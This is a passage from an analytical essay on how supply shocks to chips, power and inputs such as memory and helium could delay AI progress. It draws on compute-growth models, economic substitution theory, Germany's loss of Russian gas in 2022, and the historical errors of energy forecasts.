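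There is more doubt about the long tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. It has since added longer ones, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who published the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tasks also suit AI's strengths, since a computer can check most of the answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Delaying AI's ability to do month-long software tasks by a year may therefore not delay AGI by a year.

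The power law itself has a subtler problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This may explain some of the steady growth that Whitfill and colleagues relied on, but it can't explain the recent acceleration, which came at longer task lengths, where difficulty rises steadily with human time.

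The new measurements show that compute growth alone no longer accounts for how fast time horizon is growing. In the OpenAI data behind the forecast, the two had grown at nearly the same rate. Time horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months, or growing 10x a year, but OpenAI's compute grew by far less than that in 2025. The measurements don't test what a compute slowdown would do, because the projected slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028.

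One possible reason is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This training started from a small base, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. That source of growth ends once reinforcement learning uses a large part of their compute, and progress would then depend on total compute again. The other main possibility is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If so, a chip shortage would remove a smaller share of the growth than the forecast implies.

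### Losing nine tenths of the chips

The equations above describe steady growth, so they are poorly suited to modelling a sudden loss of compute. Several models, including *GATE* and the AI Futures Project's, calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute a developer has ever used by today's software efficiency. A modeller could use this formula in two ways to represent a company permanently losing 90% of its compute overnight, but neither works.

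A modeller could represent the shortfall by cutting the stock of past training compute by 90%. Capability would fall tenfold at once, as though the company had deleted its best model and had to retrain it on the smaller budget. This exaggerates the delay, because the company still has the model and can keep improving it. The modeller could instead cut only the flow of new training compute. Progress would then slow by about half or less, because each new algorithm would multiply all the FLOP ever spent, including FLOP spent before the algorithm existed. This understates the delay, because a company has to spend compute on a new method to benefit from it.

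The solution is to apply software efficiency only to new compute. Let X be effective compute, T the training compute spent per year and S software efficiency. Then

dX/dt = T × S

and X grows at the rate g = T × S ÷ X. A tenfold cut in T cuts g tenfold immediately. After that, g follows

dg/dt = g × (h − g)

where h is the growth rate of T × S, so g climbs back towards h. If T stays frozen at its new level, h is just the growth rate of software. Suppose effective compute was growing 12x a year before the cut. Just afterwards it grows about 1.3x a year. If software went on improving 3x a year, progress would need about 13 months to get back to half the speed of software.

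But software also slows, because the company runs fewer experiments. Let k be the factor by which research effort falls, and N the factor by which progress slows in the long run. To grow N times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, the company must have software 10/N times as good as an uncut company at the same level of capability. Better software means that the easy ideas are already gone, which slows research by a further factor of (10/N)^β. So N = k × (10/N)^β, which gives

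N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

N ranges from k, if ideas don't get harder to find, to nearly 10, if they get harder very quickly. The AI Futures Project, drawing on a survey of researchers, assumes that ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. With k = 2.5 and β = 1, progress slows fivefold.

In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, cutting a company's compute tenfold and then holding it flat slows its AI progress by a median of about 6x (80% interval 3.5x to 8x), compared with holding its compute flat without the cut. Losing future compute growth would add further delay. The estimate is probably too low because the model treats AI development as one continuous training run. If a new capability required training from scratch, the company with less compute would take far longer to do it.

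Merely stopping the growth of compute can also cause a long delay, depending on when it happens. When the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's settings, put the Automated Coder in 2030, a freeze at the start of 2027 moved it to 2039. A freeze at the start of 2029 delayed it by only about one year, because little growth was lost before the Automated Coder arrived. That later freeze had more effect on the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, which rose from 1.3 years to about 4. Under the strict proportionality of Whitfill and colleagues, a permanent freeze would eventually stop progress. The AI Futures Project's model gives a finite delay because people and AI systems keep doing research after compute stops growing.

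### Delays from longer projects

Companies that expand quickly may also lose time with no shock at all. In their essay for Epoch AI on lead times, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho estimated how long a developer waits for each kind of expansion:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
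| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures they concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion after log(67) ÷ log(2.2) = 5.3 years, around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035, equivalent to growth of about 1.5x a year instead of 2.2x.

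Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year for each step would move the date to about 2032. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the lead times accumulate. That approach fits an investor who waits for each stage to pay off before funding the next, but investors who committed to several stages at once would avoid much of the delay.

The essay also gives two estimates of the size of the effect. The main one is about a year of added lead time per tenfold increase, but near the end the essay says the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months". The table supports the one-year figure, since lead time rises by four to five years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion. If the delay shrinks in proportion, eight months per step would put the trillion-dollar cluster in 2033, and four months would put it in late 2031.

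Lead times can be much shorter when a company is in a hurry. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the usual one to two years. But Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years.

For supply shocks, the table is most useful as a guide to recovery. After a year without deliveries, compute can return to its trend only if the capacity that supported the trend still exists. A company that loses a data centre needs one to three years to replace it, or less if it can rent another. The chip industry would need about two years to re-equip a damaged fab, including 12 to 18 months waiting for machines, and four to five years to replace a destroyed one. A shock that stops construction has little effect on deliveries for the first year or two, because those chips come from existing fabs. Its effect is largest several years later.

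### Whether software could make up for missing chips

Tom Davidson, whose Full Takeoff Model is discussed earlier, makes the opposing case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that once AI systems can do AI research, better software yields more and better automated researchers on the same hardware, and they improve the software again. Sceptics reply that researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need compute.

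Epoch AI had put the sceptics' case in terms of an economic formula for combining labour (L) with capital (K):

output = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here capital stands for compute and output for the speed of software progress. The parameter ρ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is zero, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ). That limit is 32x at ρ = −0.2, about 6x at −0.4 and 2x at −1. Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to ρ = −0.4, and concluded that a software-only boom would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

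Davidson thinks such estimates overstate bottlenecks. Economists made them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. And training runs have grown so much faster than the world's supply of chips that the number of near-full-scale experiments anyone can run has fallen for a decade, without an obvious slowdown in algorithmic progress.

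This last point is his best evidence, but it can be read another way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that most past gains came from methods that help only at larger scale. If so, growing training runs may have produced the progress even as full-scale experiments became rarer, and runs would stop growing if hardware were fixed.

Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute bottlenecks slow progress only after research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on fixed hardware. Software would need to improve far less to offset a chip shortage, since an extra fourfold gain replaces a missing year of 4x compute growth.

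For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the choice of benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

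Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute speeds up too. He still considers it plausible that bottlenecks will appear later. The formula supports his caution. At ρ = −1, the speed-up can never reach 2x. A 2x speed-up would take about five times as much research labour at Epoch AI's −0.4 and about 4.5 times as much at Davidson's −0.2, so observing one can't show which of those two values is right. A speed-up well beyond 6x on roughly constant compute would rule out −0.4.

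Whether progress can keep accelerating on fixed hardware depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the number is above one, each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and if it is below one, progress slows unless compute or labour is added from outside. Forethought puts it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimates about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after research is automated. The OpenAI estimates in the labour check by Whitfill and colleagues are below one, at 0.95 for labour and compute together and about 0.64 for labour alone, which accounts for two thirds of the total. But those estimates come from a human workforce, and later AI systems would be better researchers as well as more numerous.

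Even without runaway acceleration, AI labour would reduce the effect of a compute slowdown. In the same labour check, if automated researchers made the effective workforce grow 10x a year instead of 1.6x, cutting compute growth from 4x to 2x a year would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 28%, not 45%. A supply shock would cause delays as long as Whitfill and colleagues predict only if AI contributes little to research before the shock, or if experiments limit progress however many researchers there are. Software progress could make up for the lost compute only if AI already does much of the research and small experiments reveal enough about large models.

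Automated researchers also need chips to run on. If chip production halts, they can still use the installed chips, but a shock that destroys chips or cuts their power reduces both the number of automated researchers and the experiments they can run. Anthropic's speed-up came while its compute was still growing, so it doesn't show how well AI labour can replace missing chips. Chinese developers under American export controls come closer to testing that.

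## Why a small cost share does not settle the matter

A shock delays AI only if it leaves developers short of compute, and there is a good argument that most shocks won't. AI chips are so profitable that their makers can pay almost any price for electricity or materials, leaving less profitable industries to go without. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) makes this case in detail. It was written after the war had closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, and it concludes that even a long closure probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute.

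### What dearer power would cost

TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's consumption. At the average industrial price of NT$3.81 (about 12 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, that cost around $3 billion, or 3.3% of TSMC's revenue of about $90 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of "under 3%" is slightly low.

Power costs are a larger share of the income from running chips. An H100 uses about $1,000 worth of electricity a year at American prices and rents for roughly $2 an hour, or more than $15,000 a year. The table shows both figures if power prices rise and nothing else changes. The last column shows how long the rent, minus power costs, takes to cover the chip's $30,000 price.

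| Power price | TSMC's power bill as a share of revenue | An H100's power as a share of its rent | Years to repay the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | 3.3% | 7% | 2.1 |
| Doubled | 6.7% | 13% | 2.3 |
| Tenfold | 33% | 67% | 6.0 |

TSMC's operating margin is above 50%, so a doubling of its power costs would reduce the margin by only about three points. A tenfold rise would cut it to around 20%, and a rise of about 16-fold would eliminate it. TSMC could also pass the cost on to its customers. In Epoch AI's illustration, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers about $10,000. If power is 3.3% of the suppliers' revenue, a tenfold rise in power costs adds about $3,000 to the suppliers' costs, a tenth of Nvidia's gross profit on the chip.

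A data centre that is already running would also stay open. Even at ten times the power price, an H100 earns $5,000 a year more than its electricity costs, whereas switching it off would earn nothing. A new data centre is harder to justify, because a chip that needs six years to pay for itself may be obsolete before then. The real payback takes longer than the table shows, since the owner also pays for buildings, networking and staff. Epoch AI thinks that a 10% to 20% rise in total costs could stop some projects, especially at smaller cloud companies with thin margins. It adds that Nvidia could respond by cutting its prices, or developers could build in the United States instead.

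All of this concerns price shocks. If a grid can't deliver the power, a high margin helps only if the government or the market diverts power from other users. Epoch AI suspects that Taiwan and South Korea would ration other businesses before they rationed fabs.

### From cost shares to output

Economists have a general version of the small-share argument. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, gives the effect of trouble in one industry on the output of a whole economy:

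percentage change in output ≈ industry's sales ÷ GDP × percentage change in the industry's productivity

If oil sales are 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less productive, output falls by about 0.02%. This is because buyers in a competitive market keep buying oil until the last barrel is worth only what they pay for it. When they lose a few barrels, they give up the least valuable uses, so the loss is roughly the price of those barrels. The number of supply chains that depend on oil doesn't change this estimate, because the price already reflects that dependence.

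In the United States, Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of about 4% of GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to the two should do equal damage, which is hard to believe when the shocks are large. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain that the theorem is exact only for tiny changes. As a shortage deepens, buyers who can't replace the input have to give up increasingly valuable uses, so they bid up its price and its share of spending rises. Baqaee and Farhi therefore estimate the damage using the average of the input's shares before and after the shock.

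Baqaee and Farhi apply their method to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Crude oil's share of world GDP rose from 1.8% in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and production fell about 13% below trend. With the original share, the loss of world output is 1.8% × 13% = 0.23%. With the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, it is 0.61%, or 2.6 times as much. This is still a small loss, but it leaves out the financial trouble and weak demand that often follow an oil shock. The method also requires the share after the shock, which forecasters can only guess beforehand.

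A forecaster can instead start from the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily buyers can replace an input with others. At σ = 0, they need it in fixed proportion to everything else. At σ = 1, they replace it so readily that its share of spending never changes. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard formula that combines σ with the input's share of costs, s. If a fraction g of the input remains and the supply of everything else is unchanged, then

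output = [s × g^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s]^(σ/(σ−1))

They calculated the middle row of the table below for German gas, and the same formula gives the other two rows. Each figure is the output lost when a fifth of the input disappears.

| Input's share of costs | No substitution (σ = 0) | Very little (σ = 0.05) | Easy (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 2.2% |

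When buyers can't replace an input at all, the loss from a shortage doesn't depend on the input's share of costs. A little flexibility removes most of the loss if the input is a small share of costs, but only about half if it is a tenth.

High-bandwidth memory is probably close to the bottom row. It is the most expensive part of an AI chip, so it must account for at least a third or so of the $10,000 that Nvidia pays suppliers, or roughly a tenth of the selling price. Losing a fifth of the memory would reduce new AI compute by about 2% according to Hulten's theorem, and by 10% with very little substitution. The short-run figure could be nearer 20%, because a finished chip design takes a fixed number of memory stacks. However, even at σ = 0.05, the formula implies that the price of memory would rise about tenfold. Manufacturers would then have a strong reason to convert their ordinary memory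 lines, so a shortage that deep would probably ease as fast as they could convert them.

Helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and as an inert gas, is closer to the top row, although the 0.1% is only an illustration. Chipmakers can't easily do without it, but they need so little that they could pay many times the usual price. At σ = 0.05, losing a fifth of the supply would raise the price about 80-fold, but many other users would give up their helium long before the price rose that far.

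Baqaee (2025) points out in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that Hulten's theorem also assumes perfect competition. When sellers have market power, an input's sales no longer measure its value. If Nvidia lacks the $4,000 of memory a chip needs, it loses a $40,000 sale. The high margins that let AI chip companies outbid other buyers for parts therefore also increase the loss from each missing part, so the cost share understates the damage.

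### Germany without Russian gas

The best recent test of these ideas came when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany got 55% of its gas from Russia, and politicians argued about whether the economy could survive without it. Less than two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) predicted in *What if?* that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of GDP.

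Bachmann and colleagues estimated that other countries could supply only a little more gas, leaving Germany about 50% short. Power stations could cut that shortfall by 20 points by switching to coal, but everyone else would have to use 30% less gas. A detailed model of 30 industries in 40 countries gave a loss of only 0.2% to 0.3% of GDP. Because the result depended heavily on how easily firms could replace gas, they also tried the simple formula with σ = 0.1, which is lower than most published estimates. That gave a loss of 2.2%, and they added a margin for effects that the model left out.

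The critics thought this far too low. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such use of mathematical models irresponsible. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, estimated a loss of up to 5.1%. Estimates in studies funded by trade unions or business groups ranged from 6% to 12.7%. Many critics expected failures to cascade, with a lack of gas stopping glassmakers, then bottle makers, then drug companies. In effect, they assumed that σ is close to zero all along the supply chain.

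Russia sharply cut gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used 20% less gas than in the same months of the previous three years, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. According to data available in October 2023, GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year, and then stagnated. Without any substitution for gas, industrial production would have fallen by about 26%, but Moll and colleagues found no meaningful fall. Gas rose from about 1% to 4% of national spending, and Baqaee and Farhi's method, which averages the two shares, gives a loss of about 0.6%.

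GDP figures can't show what would have happened without the cut-off, so they don't favour an estimate of 1% over one of 3%. They do make the highest estimates very hard to defend, since a 12% loss would mean that Germany had been about to grow by 12%. Moll and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original prediction, have an interest in this verdict, but they are open about what the prediction got wrong. It left out the effect of falling consumer demand on production. Gas use in power stations fell by only 2%, partly because French nuclear plants were out of service and a drought reduced hydropower. Extra gas from Norway, the United States and elsewhere made up for this, reaching 33% of previous consumption, far more than the prediction had allowed for.

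Two other conditions helped. Germany had months to prepare, although Moll and colleagues calculate that it would have got through the winter with storage 25% full even if Russian gas had stopped in April. The government also preserved the incentive to save gas by paying households and firms a fixed sum based on their past use, so they still paid the full market price for any extra gas. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, argues that this was crucial because the models assume that price signals still work.

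The result most relevant to AI is that output in chemicals, metals, paper and other energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20%, while the rest of industry barely shrank. BASF moved ammonia production to its plants abroad, including in the United States, and imported the ammonia. As Hassan says, gas may have been a major shock for BASF but not for the economy as a whole. Someone forecasting when AI will reach a milestone cares about one industry, not the whole economy. Germany also relied on foreign producers who still had cheap gas, but if the world's supply of AI chips falls, there is nowhere else to import them from.

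### Taking compute from other users

A single company can respond to a shortage by buying or renting chips that others would have used. Baqaee and Farhi describe the general pattern. Industries mostly depend on one another, but firms within an industry can replace one another, so a shock to one firm does less damage than its size suggests and a shock to a whole industry does more. The leading AI developers can therefore increase their share of the world's compute, which is the second buffer against supply shocks.

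Frontier labs had plenty of room to increase their share of AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents, or 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation. The frontier AI labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. The rest went to advertising and recommendation systems, cloud customers, smaller developers, and areas such as biology and robotics.

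Suppose these three companies hold a quarter of the world's compute and want to quadruple their own in a year. If the world's stock triples from 1 unit to 3, they need to grow from 0.25 to 1, which takes 38% of the new chips. If a shock halves chip production, the stock only doubles, but they can still reach their target by taking 75% of the new chips, and nobody else has to give up a chip they already use. If they had started with half of the stock, however, they would need all 2 units at the end of the year, including every chip that others already use, so the same shock would stop them from reaching their target.

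The time until a group of companies runs out of room depends on its share and on how much faster it grows than the world's stock:

years = log(1 ÷ share) ÷ log(companies' growth ÷ world growth)

| Starting share | World stock grows 3x a year | World stock grows 2x a year | World stock stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8 years | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 50% | 2.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
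| 75% | 1.0 year | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |

These are upper limits for companies growing 4x a year, because they assume that everyone else eventually gives up every chip. Epoch AI points out that long-term cloud contracts tie up much of the remaining compute. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute, and both need a large part of theirs for the advertising businesses that help pay for new data centres. Buying more compute also raises its price. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in early 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI.

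Some of this trade also just moves compute between leading developers. When Anthropic rented xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, Anthropic gained compute and xAI lost it, so the three developers' combined share didn't change. Such a transfer helps if the forecast is about the single best AI system, because only one company has to build it. It helps less if progress depends on several leading companies experimenting in parallel.

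The leading companies are using up this buffer even without a shock. If production had halted in 2026, they could have kept growing for perhaps a year. After several more years of the same trends, a halt would slow them almost immediately.

### Which inputs the argument covers

The same arithmetic applies to inputs. If supply falls by a fifth and chip companies keep buying as much as before, other users have to absorb the whole shortfall. The larger chipmaking's share of supply, the larger the percentage by which they have to cut back. The shares below are Epoch AI's, except for helium, where Epoch AI cites an outside estimate.

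| Input | Share already in use for chips | Cut that other users would have to make |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Taiwan | 8% (TSMC) | 22% |
| Most advanced processor wafers | 12% (four largest AI chip designers) | 23% |
| Helium | 24% (all chipmakers) | 26% |
| High-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging | Over 90% (four largest AI chip designers) | More than they use |

Cuts of 22% to 26% are large, but German industry and households together used about 22% less gas within months. The reassuring argument from small cost shares therefore holds for electricity and helium in a price shock, and in a moderate quantity shock if governments let chip companies keep their supplies. In Taiwan, the government would have to protect the fabs' electricity, and few voters would accept blackouts at home to keep a fab open. Chip companies would compete for helium with other users, including hospitals with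 MRI scanners, and the gas would also have to reach the fabs in time.

The argument fails for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Other buyers have less than 10% of the supply, so if a fifth of the total were lost, AI chip designers would be at least 11% short even if they got everything that remained. One designer could outbid another, but the group would stay short until suppliers built or converted more capacity. ASML's lithography machines are an even harder case because each one is used to make chips for years. Losing new machines would hardly affect this year's chip output but would reduce output in later years.

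AI companies may not always be able to make up for a wafer shortage by outbidding other buyers. They can outbid phone makers while AI's share is 12%. If AI used 40% of the output of the world's lithography machines, as Europe 2031's projection requires, other buyers would have to cut back by a third for AI to keep its full supply after a loss of a fifth of that output. Some data centres already can't get electricity by outbidding others, because a site without a grid connection can't buy power from its neighbours at any price.

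## What the record of energy forecasts shows

Compute forecasts are too recent to show how large an allowance they should make for shocks, because most of the years they cover haven't arrived. American agencies, utilities and economists have projected energy use decades ahead since the 1950s, and researchers have checked many of those projections against the outcome. Like compute forecasters, energy forecasters worked with smooth exponential trends, plants that took years to build, and suppliers in places where wars and embargoes happen.

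### Forecasts from before the oil shocks

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with actual use. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo assumed that energy use would keep growing 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades, and would reach 201 exajoules (EJ). Actual use was 103 EJ. The forecasters knew the starting level, so the whole error came from the growth rate, which turned out to be little more than 1% a year.

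After the embargo, forecasters lowered their estimates, but not by enough. In 1975 one of the people behind the official figure cut it to 172 EJ, less than a third of the correction it needed. In 1979 the leading economic modellers Hudson and Jorgenson still expected 168 EJ, even though the oil and electricity prices they assumed for 2000 were about right. They had estimated from past data how the economy used energy, but the shocks changed those patterns. Households and manufacturers learned to do the same things with less energy, and continued to do so after prices fell.

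A 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, was about right for 1980 only because two errors cancelled. It underestimated growth in the 1960s and missed the slowdown of the 1970s. Its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high.

Before 1973, energy use and economic output rose together so closely that forecasters calculated one from the other. The oil embargo that year broke the link. Compute-based timelines depend on a similar link between compute and capability. If a chip shortage led developers to use their chips more efficiently, compute could fall far short of a forecast while AI capabilities fell short by less.

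Electric utilities built power stations based on such forecasts. American electricity demand had been growing about 7% a year, which doubles it every ten years, and a large power station took nearly that long to plan and build. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth dropped to a few per cent. A utility that expanded for ten years of 7% growth but got 3% would have had about a third of its capacity idle. Utilities cancelled many of their orders, and by the 1980s nobody was ordering new reactors. The Washington Public Power Supply System finished only one of the five reactors it started, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

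More elaborate models didn't make forecasts much more accurate. Craig and colleagues cite a review of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982 in which statistical models of the economy did no better than trend lines and judgement. California's Energy Commission did better with a simple physical check. By the late 1970s, nearly every home in the Sacramento valley had an air conditioner, so the commission correctly expected demand growth to slow. A similar check for AI timelines is to work out what share of the world's chips the largest training run would need.

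### How the EIA has scored its own projections

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has published an Annual Energy Outlook (AEO) almost every year since 1982. It also compares its main projection, the "reference case", with what actually happened. The table gives some results from EIA's *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021*. The error is the average size of the gap between projection and outcome, whether the projection was too high or too low. The four rows on generation cover only editions from 2007 onwards.

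| Quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Natural gas consumption | 8.9% | 55% |
| Natural gas price for power stations | 46.9% | 58% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 33% |
| Coal-fired generation | 48.8% | 98% |
| Gas-fired generation | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
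| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |

EIA's forecast errors for gas prices were five times as large as those for US gas consumption. Energy users mostly keep buying through a shortage and pay more, so shocks show up in prices first. In 2002, EIA projected that power stations would pay $3.82 per thousand cubic feet of gas in 2006, but they paid $7.15, according to Resilience's *Do EIA natural gas forecasts contain systematic errors?* Of the 22 EIA projections of gas prices for 2000 to 2006 in the same article, 21 were too low.

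The errors for total consumption were also small partly because errors for individual sectors cancelled out. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, split EIA's five-year-ahead forecasts from 1982 to 1998 by sector. On average, the forecasts for total energy use were only 0.1% off, but EIA overestimated industry's use by 5.9% and underestimated transport's by 4.5%. They found no sign that the sector forecasts improved over two decades. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the parts. Dean's forecast of the world's chip stock was close because of similar cancellation.

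Some of EIA's errors arise because its reference case assumes that current laws stay in force and that tax credits expire on schedule, but governments have usually tightened efficiency rules and renewed the credits. EIA therefore overestimated the energy used per dollar of GDP in 96% of its projections, and underestimated wind and solar in at least 80%. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) describes the projections as what could happen under the stated assumptions. The AI Futures Project's condition that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible" can likewise be broken in only one direction, because development can go slower than that but not faster. Errors from such a condition will lean in that direction, however sensible the condition is.

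Forecasters can't reliably correct a projection by subtracting past bias, because the bias can change direction. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* (Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern, 2009) found that EIA's errors for particular fuels and sectors often kept the same sign for years. But between EIA's *AEO Retrospective Review* of its projections up to 2011 and the review a decade later, the share of gas price projections that had been too high rose from 24% to 58%, while the share for crude oil output fell from 62% to 32%. Drillers had learned to get oil and gas out of shale, which made gas cheap and oil plentiful. EIA had published side cases with larger resources and faster technical progress, but even those underestimated how quickly oil output would rise.

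Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested the effect of adjusting new projections by the typical past error for 18 quantities. The adjustment made the projections worse for most quantities. The exceptions were coal production and household energy use. EIA's projections for 10 of the 18 were less accurate than repeating the latest known value, partly because the test years, 2003 to 2014, included several trends that had stalled.

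### Solar power grew faster than the models allowed

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake with solar power, underestimating its growth. A well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra shows that in every edition of its outlook, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected roughly constant yearly installations. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the IEA expected in its 2018 outlook that yearly additions would decline to 90 gigawatts by 2035. The world added more than 300 gigawatts in 2023. In 2017 the IEA projected that total solar capacity would reach 1,800 gigawatts in 2050, a level the world passed in 2024.

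Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, points out that the IEA's forecast of flat solar installations was inconsistent as well as wrong. Solar panels have become 20% to 25% cheaper with each doubling of total production. The world had about 500 gigawatts of them at the end of 2018, so installing 100 gigawatts a year for two decades would multiply the total by five and cut the cost by 40% to 50%. It would be odd for sales to stay flat while the price fell that much. Koomey suspects that the IEA treated government policy as the main driver of solar power, and that its model may have contained arbitrary limits on how much solar a grid could take.

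The IEA was not the only forecaster to underestimate solar power. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of solar system costs from nine modelling teams. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected a fall as high as 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Way and colleagues also found that costs fell faster than in the scenarios that assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. This comparison matters because the modelling teams would say that they make projections under assumptions, not forecasts.

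Many of the models set a minimum cost for solar and a cap on how quickly the world could install panels. Modellers added these limits because, in a model where solar gets cheaper as people buy more of it, purchases would otherwise soon grow implausibly fast. Actual costs then fell below one minimum after another.

Some compute forecasts, including Europe 2031 and Dean's, also assume that chipmaking capacity will soon limit growth. The limits they assume are better documented than the IEA's were, because lithography machines can be counted. Still, the chip stock grew faster in 2025 than forecasters had expected, and the record of solar forecasts gives some reason not to trust the predicted timing of a slowdown until one appears in the data.

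### Forecasts of computing's own electricity use

The closest precedent is a series of forecasts about how much electricity computers would need. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy would take half of the grid's output within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then added up the equipment and found that all the country's computers, office machines and network gear used 2% to 3% of its electricity, but by then the claim had spread widely. Koomey and others later examined how energy analysts and journalists had "unwittingly contributed to the spread of inaccurate information", as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts?* (2002) puts it.

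Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that data centres did about 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. They counted the world's servers, storage drives and network equipment and estimated how much electricity each type used. Other analysts had predicted in the 2010s that data centres' electricity use would triple or quadruple within a decade. An analyst in 2010 who correctly predicted the growth in computing but assumed constant efficiency would have overestimated 2018 electricity use about sixfold.

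The electricity needed for a given amount of computing fell by about 20% a year as chips improved, operators ran many customers' programs on one server instead of leaving servers idle, and work moved from small server rooms to large, efficient sites. The last two gains came from eliminating waste, and an operator can eliminate the same waste only once.

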